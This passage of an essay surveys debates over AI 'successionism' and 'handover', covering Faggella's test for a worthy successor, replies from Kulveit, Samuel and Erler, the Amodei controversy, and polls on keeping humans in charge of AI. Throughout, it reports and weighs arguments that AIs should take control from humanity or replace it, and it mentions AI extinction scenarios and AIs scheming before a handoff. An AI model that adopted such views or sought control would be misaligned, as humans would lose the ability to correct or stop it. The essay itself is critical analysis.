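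The third is conscious and endlessly inventive, and it kills everyone. It still meets the standard, because neither the definition nor the two traits mention how the successor treats the people it succeeds. Scott Alexander's alien fleet could also meet it, even while attacking. Faggella does care about how people are treated. He told Sutner's podcast that humanity would probably "fade out" soon after artificial general intelligence arrived, and that although he doubted we would have much control, we could try for "a nice way of bowing out". But that is a hope about the handover, not part of what makes the successor worthy.

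By the same test, a handover is premature until the machine has both traits and people can tell that it does. This makes Faggella much less of an accelerationist than his vocabulary suggests.

### A mansion, an academy and a podcast

In 2025, Faggella held a gathering on the "posthuman transition" at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. In *Perchance to Dream*, Tangermann quotes him boasting on LinkedIn that the guests included founders of AI companies valued at between $100 million and $5 billion, and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". Faggella said he held the event because the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity and don't talk about it.

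The New York symposium followed in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Besides the lab employees, Vox found people from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke in opposition, saying he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella called him brave for entering probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Over drinks afterward, a biologist proposed asking AI to work out how best to merge with humans and then taking it "off the leash", and said he expected only a select group of humans to make it through.

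The guests on Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, are more divided than the people in that room were. The British cosmologist Martin Rees holds a view close to Faggella's. According to Faggella's notes to *Martin Rees*, Rees, like Sutton, sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build their own successors. Rees thinks wasting the chance of a far more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than losing our species. The episode's title gives his condition: "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

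Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, questions whether there should be a "successor" at all. In Faggella's notes to *Joe Carlsmith*, the successor is our own civilization, made wiser by AI tools that help people think more clearly and do better philosophy. Carlsmith's answer has an advantage over Rees's because a wiser civilization could still decide to step aside later, a decision it could not reverse once it had done so.

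MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Trajectory* lists other guests who want humans to remain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears under the title "AGI That Saves Room for Us", and Dileep George of Google DeepMind under "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor". Faggella evidently enjoys debate, and appearing on his show is not evidence that someone is a successionist.

### Whether anyone could apply the test

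Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. Asking it won't help much, because a system that has learned from human writing can describe grief convincingly whether or not it has ever felt any. People who wrongly decide that a conscious AI feels nothing may mistreat it for years, but they can find out and stop. Handing the world to an unconscious AI and then dying out would be a worse mistake, because there may be nobody left to discover it.

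In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose a more modest kind of successor. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our extinction. But if a changing climate or an incurable virus were slowly killing us off, they would want AI-driven robots ready to preserve some of what was best in us. These robots should be at least conscious *or* rational, a lower bar than Faggella's. They even suggest that a rogue superintelligence that wiped us out might count as a "super-successor", since humans had created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had descendants, some of them good.

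Alexandre Erler replied in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that this was unlikely. In the standard stories about AI risk, a powerful and typically non-conscious machine perversely pursues a goal that people gave it, for instance by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. People built the machine as a tool, and Erler sees little reason to expect that it would happen to have the qualities anyone wants in a successor.

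He also doubts that rationality without experience would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, writing novels and playing the piano superbly but aware of none of it, with nobody else to read or listen. To him, there seems to be little value in either that life or a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, making wonderful progress in science and culture with no conscious observer anywhere. He thinks the case for creating successors would be far stronger if they were conscious.

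Erler was not writing about Faggella, but his reply supports Faggella's insistence on consciousness and raises a problem for Faggella's timetable. If AGI arrives soon and humanity fades out soon after, the system that replaces us will probably be one that a company built to be useful. It might be conscious by accident, but relying on that would put the flame at risk.

The two traits may also conflict. An AI that is free to remake itself could change whatever gives it experiences. If feeling things turned out to be slow or took too many resources, a system that kept improving its ability to survive might get rid of feeling altogether. Making consciousness the overriding goal has its own risks, because the most efficient way to produce bliss might be a galaxy full of identical minds having the same blissful moment, with no friendships, jokes or disagreements. Anyone who maximizes one or two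 features of human life is assuming that the others don't matter.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* argues that once opponents of succession say what makes humans valuable, they have to admit that something else might have more of it. The commenter therefore thinks it is too early to rule out every form of successionism. That seems fair, but it is also too early to act on any of them, because the same uncertainty applies to what Faggella wants to pass on.

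### Central control or none

Sutton was a guest on Faggella's podcast in August 2024, in an episode called "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". They agree on much but disagree about whether anyone should be in charge. In his UCLA abstract, Sutton writes that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and look for decentralized cooperation. His argument that succession will happen starts from the absence of a world authority, and he doesn't seem to want one.

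Faggella wants humanity to decide together, before AGI arrives, what comes next. He has run a podcast series asking guests what AGI governance should try to do and what regulators should do now. Guests included Mike Brown, former director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, who discussed cooperation and competition between the US and China.

Sutton's suspicion of central control is reasonable. A body strong enough to stop every AI lab in the world could use that power for other things, and it might approve the wrong successor. Faggella has admitted that he doesn't expect us to have much control. But most powerful machines would probably fail his test, and without some coordination, the first group to build one could release it whether it passed or not. Sutton himself predicts that power will go to whatever is most intelligent, and his argument doesn't require the winner to be conscious.

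## The pro-human replies and the claim of a species-level divide

People reject successionism for different reasons, not all of them compatible. Brad Carson's is the simplest. "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us," he told Faggella's symposium, according to Vox. If AI stays a tool, nobody needs to look for a worthy successor.

Carson was careful to call this an option. Companies could build systems that do a job and want nothing for themselves, and governments could require them to. But his answer doesn't cover what people should do if someone builds a conscious machine anyway. Larry Page's complaint would apply to anyone who called that machine a tool.

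### Value, dignity and legitimacy

Sigal Samuel, who reported on the symposium, grew up with a Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper. One reads "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me." She thinks more and more people have forgotten the second slip. When successionists say a more valuable species could take our place, she asks to whom it would be more valuable. In her view, value is always value to someone, not value from some cosmic vantage point, "and we're valuable to us."

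Samuel's argument is a good reply to Sutton's point of view of the universe and to Faggella's "cosmic questions", because neither man can say who is doing the ranking. But a conscious AI would also be someone, and would be valuable to itself. The argument therefore gives people no reason to step aside and the AI no reason to spare them. It also needs limits, since any nation can make the same claim about itself, and that doesn't entitle it to mistreat its neighbors.

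Samuel concedes to the successionists that people will not look the same in a thousand or a million years. Farming reshaped our jaws, and algorithms are reshaping our attention. She therefore wants a revised humanism that doesn't tie human worth to a fixed list of traits. It would help people decide which changes to themselves to embrace and which to refuse, such as brain chips that read minds or edits to the DNA of all future generations. She thinks classical humanism has no good answer to this, and quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls it "the naive version of humanism".

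Samuel's example of the usual pro-human response is Pope Leo XIV. In his 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, he warns that new forms of dehumanization threaten human dignity, and writes that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Samuel takes this to mean that people may use technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. She finds this response insufficient because "human" has never been a fixed category.

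That may be a little unfair to Leo, since people can remain profoundly human in how they treat one another even if their bodies change a good deal. He and Samuel have a more basic disagreement about dignity. In Catholic teaching, dignity comes from God, so people have it whether or not anyone values them, and no machine can earn a better claim by being cleverer or happier. That makes Leo's position very hard for a successionist to argue with, but a nonbeliever needs another reason to accept it.

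Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, tries to avoid the question of value. In an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he appeals to "basic legitimacy". He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, that successionism denies them this, and that the main ways to bring succession about are force and trickery. This objection would apply even to a successor that passed Faggella's test. Sutton ought to accept it, since he told Patel that change should be voluntary.

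Succession could also happen gradually, without force or trickery. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labor and thinking, it can weaken voting, consumer choice and other ways people control their societies, without a sudden takeover. People might agree to every step and still end up unable to refuse.

Kulveit adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might come later, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough. He allows that a much wiser humanity might someday decide, after reflection, to hand over control. He also criticizes arguments from his own side. He says defenses that rely on AI being incapable will fail as it improves, and he calls flat denials that AIs could matter morally "unsound". If Carson's tool argument depends on such a denial, this criticism applies to it too.

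### Does successionism spread because it is comforting?

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. He starts from the distress of the people who build AI. They know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours would probably not stay under our control, yet they work every day to make AI more powerful. This is uncomfortable because nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe, and fear being on the wrong side of history, while still feeling that technology generally makes life better.

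Kulveit argues that ideas tend to spread when they relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding clashing beliefs. Successionism relieves a lot of it at once, because in this view AI developers are heroes, history is on their side, and the future will be good. People could put the view together largely from existing ideas and attitudes: disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, Moravec's picture of machines as our children, and a general sense that progress can't be stopped. Kulveit notes that other beliefs can also relieve the discomfort, such as the belief that it is safer if the good guys build AGI first.

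But a comforting belief can also be true. A nervous passenger may believe that the plane will land safely only because the alternative is unbearable, and the passenger will almost certainly be right. Kulveit says at the start that he is setting truth aside, but he also calls successionism "false and dangerous", and readers who have just learned that a belief relieves distress may reject it before seeing the evidence. His method can also be used against his own side, because fear of AI can attract people by giving them a terrible secret and a part in saving the world.

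Kulveit's theory predicts that the pressure will be greatest among people close to AGI, both in time and in their social circles. The AI company researcher at the symposium who was cheerful about extinction fits this well. De Garis doesn't, since he became a Cosmist when AGI looked decades away and it gave him nightmares. Kulveit could answer that he is explaining how an idea spreads, and that its first believers may have had other motives. But about half of de Garis's audiences also voted to build artilects, and not all of them were trying to come to terms with working at an AI lab. Kulveit quotes successionists but gives no data on who holds the view, so his theory is plausible but untested for now.

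### Handover and replacement

Most of the people involved in the argument that broke out in November 2026 want humans to survive and live well, but they disagree about whether humans should stay in charge. This makes it hard to divide them into humanity's friends and its opponents.

After three weeks in San Francisco, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo published *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay about what she was hearing there. It begins with someone at a big AI lab who told her that a benevolent AI would end up ruling everyone. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everybody dying. Teslo separates people like him from those who would welcome extinction, such as Ginevra Davis, who wrote in Arena that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Teslo says there is little she can say to that group, and she doesn't think its view is common.

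She worries more about handoverism, in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to AI. Scott Alexander defended it in October in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh's summary of the essay in *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026), successionists want AI to rule the Earth even if it overrides human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. In the version Alexander seems to like most, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. This is consistent with what he wrote about the alien fleet, because nobody had invited the fleet.

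The two views differ about whose interests the AI should serve. A handover that leads to people's deaths has failed by its supporters' own standard, but a successionist might count the same future as a success if the machines were good enough.

The divide is less clear in practice. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, much more intelligent and much faster than people. Before handing off, the blogger would want strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming, and would want them to have stable preferences, real ability at philosophy, and a record of good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company. Humans could keep nearby resources, while AIs used distant parts of space to create as much value as possible.

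This plan doesn't require anyone to die, but it doesn't put human interests first. If what people want conflicts with what is objectively valuable, Bentham's Bulldog would choose what is valuable. The essay compares handing over power to electing representatives, which people already do. But voters can remove their representatives, and it is hard to see how they could do the same to a superintelligence. One route the essay recommends is giving digital minds political rights, after which they would eventually outnumber everyone else.

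This helps explain why critics lump handover and replacement together. Either way, humans lose control, probably for good, and their survival depends on machines continuing to care about them. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, and what democracy would mean in such a world. Torres made a similar argument about transhumanists' plans.

These are good reasons to fear that a handover could turn into a replacement, but the two are still different. Eight billion people living comfortably under an AI government may be humiliated, but they would still exist, and most parents would care about that.

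Parekh also reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people who work outside the labs are handoverists, with a higher share among those in core roles inside them. People have quoted the figure widely, but it is her impression from a few weeks of conversations in one city. It also seems to include people who are merely resigned to a handover, like the man at the start of her essay. Williams (2026), *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, presents it as the share of the community that "supports handover", which is a stronger claim.

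### Amodei's denial

On November 25, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

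Mills contrasted these remarks with statements by two of his rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination to gain efficiency or security. He distinguished AI governing people from AI doing particular tasks, such as driving or designing cancer drugs. He also accused his competitors of posturing. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026), he said they talk about human control while selling products that automate just as much as his.

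Amodei's distinction is clear enough for driving a car but less clear for an AI that hands out a country's resources, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he had described an economy run that way as a possibility, not as something he wanted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

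Connor Williams, the critic who repeated Teslo's figure, does not accept the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh lists one of these leaders, the co-founder Tom Brown, as expecting a "handoff". Such statements are weaker evidence about Amodei's own beliefs than about the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, concluded that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements.

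In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that building machines to replace people is incompatible with a truly democratic approach, because nobody voted for that and nobody would. The argument doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere, and it applies equally to Altman and Wang, whose companies are trying to build much the same thing.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that most AI companies and their leaders know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as a handover is not to build superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has proposed using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. But by Mowshowitz's account, even that would require a limit on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. So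 far nobody has explained convincingly how humans would control something much more intelligent than they are.

### De Garis's forecast and the voters

De Garis's audiences split roughly evenly on whether to build artilects, and he expected political parties to form around the question. But in 2026 polls, most Americans wanted humans to stay in charge of AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Of those surveyed, 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 percent viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. An AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten want AI kept under human control.

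These numbers support Kulveit's claim about what most people want, but they are about handover, and Blue Rose deliberately asked about hopeful futures in which people survive. Support for replacing humanity would presumably be much lower.

De Garis instead asked whether to build godlike machines despite the risk. The public looks more divided on that question. In the Blue Rose survey, 58 percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and 45 percent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos 2026) describes a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These figures are within or close to the 40 to 60 percent range of de Garis's shows of hands. But someone who wouldn't push the button isn't necessarily a Cosmist and may just want better medicines.

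Poll results on AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports a two-option poll in which 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 percent chose it, while 52 percent said they were more concerned than excited and 9 percent said they were more excited than concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

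For differences between the parties, the best evidence comes from polls about the speed of AI development, which Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, brought together:

| Poll, 2026 | Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 60% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 58% | 41% |
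| AP-NORC, September | Developing too fast | 64% | 76% | Not separate | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 74% | 59% |

Most Republicans shared the worry in three of the four polls, but Democrats worried more, by 10 points in January and by more than 20 in each of the autumn polls. Some of the increase may come from differences in the questions. Politicians have also given voters a reason to take sides. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats used this against Republicans in the midterm campaign. In November, Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

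Conservatives make the same case. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, along with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

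This makes the dispute hard to place in the usual political categories. Samuel says that successionists have links to the authoritarian right, and points to investors such as Marc Andreessen who admire e/acc and want to build cities outside the control of democratic governments. Those links are real, but they don't show that the investors want machines to succeed us. Kulveit quotes a line from Andreessen's manifesto that Carson could also have said: "we are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology".

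No major US party has formed around the question of which species should be dominant. According to the AP-NORC poll, Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, which might leave room for a new one. But that party's voters might care more about their jobs than about their species. In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) surveyed people in 11 countries in spring 2024. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but AI's effect on employment mattered more than ideology. Support for strict rules was highest when firms cut jobs without increasing their profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. De Garis expected species dominance to replace the old question of who should own capital, but voters in this survey still responded to the old question.
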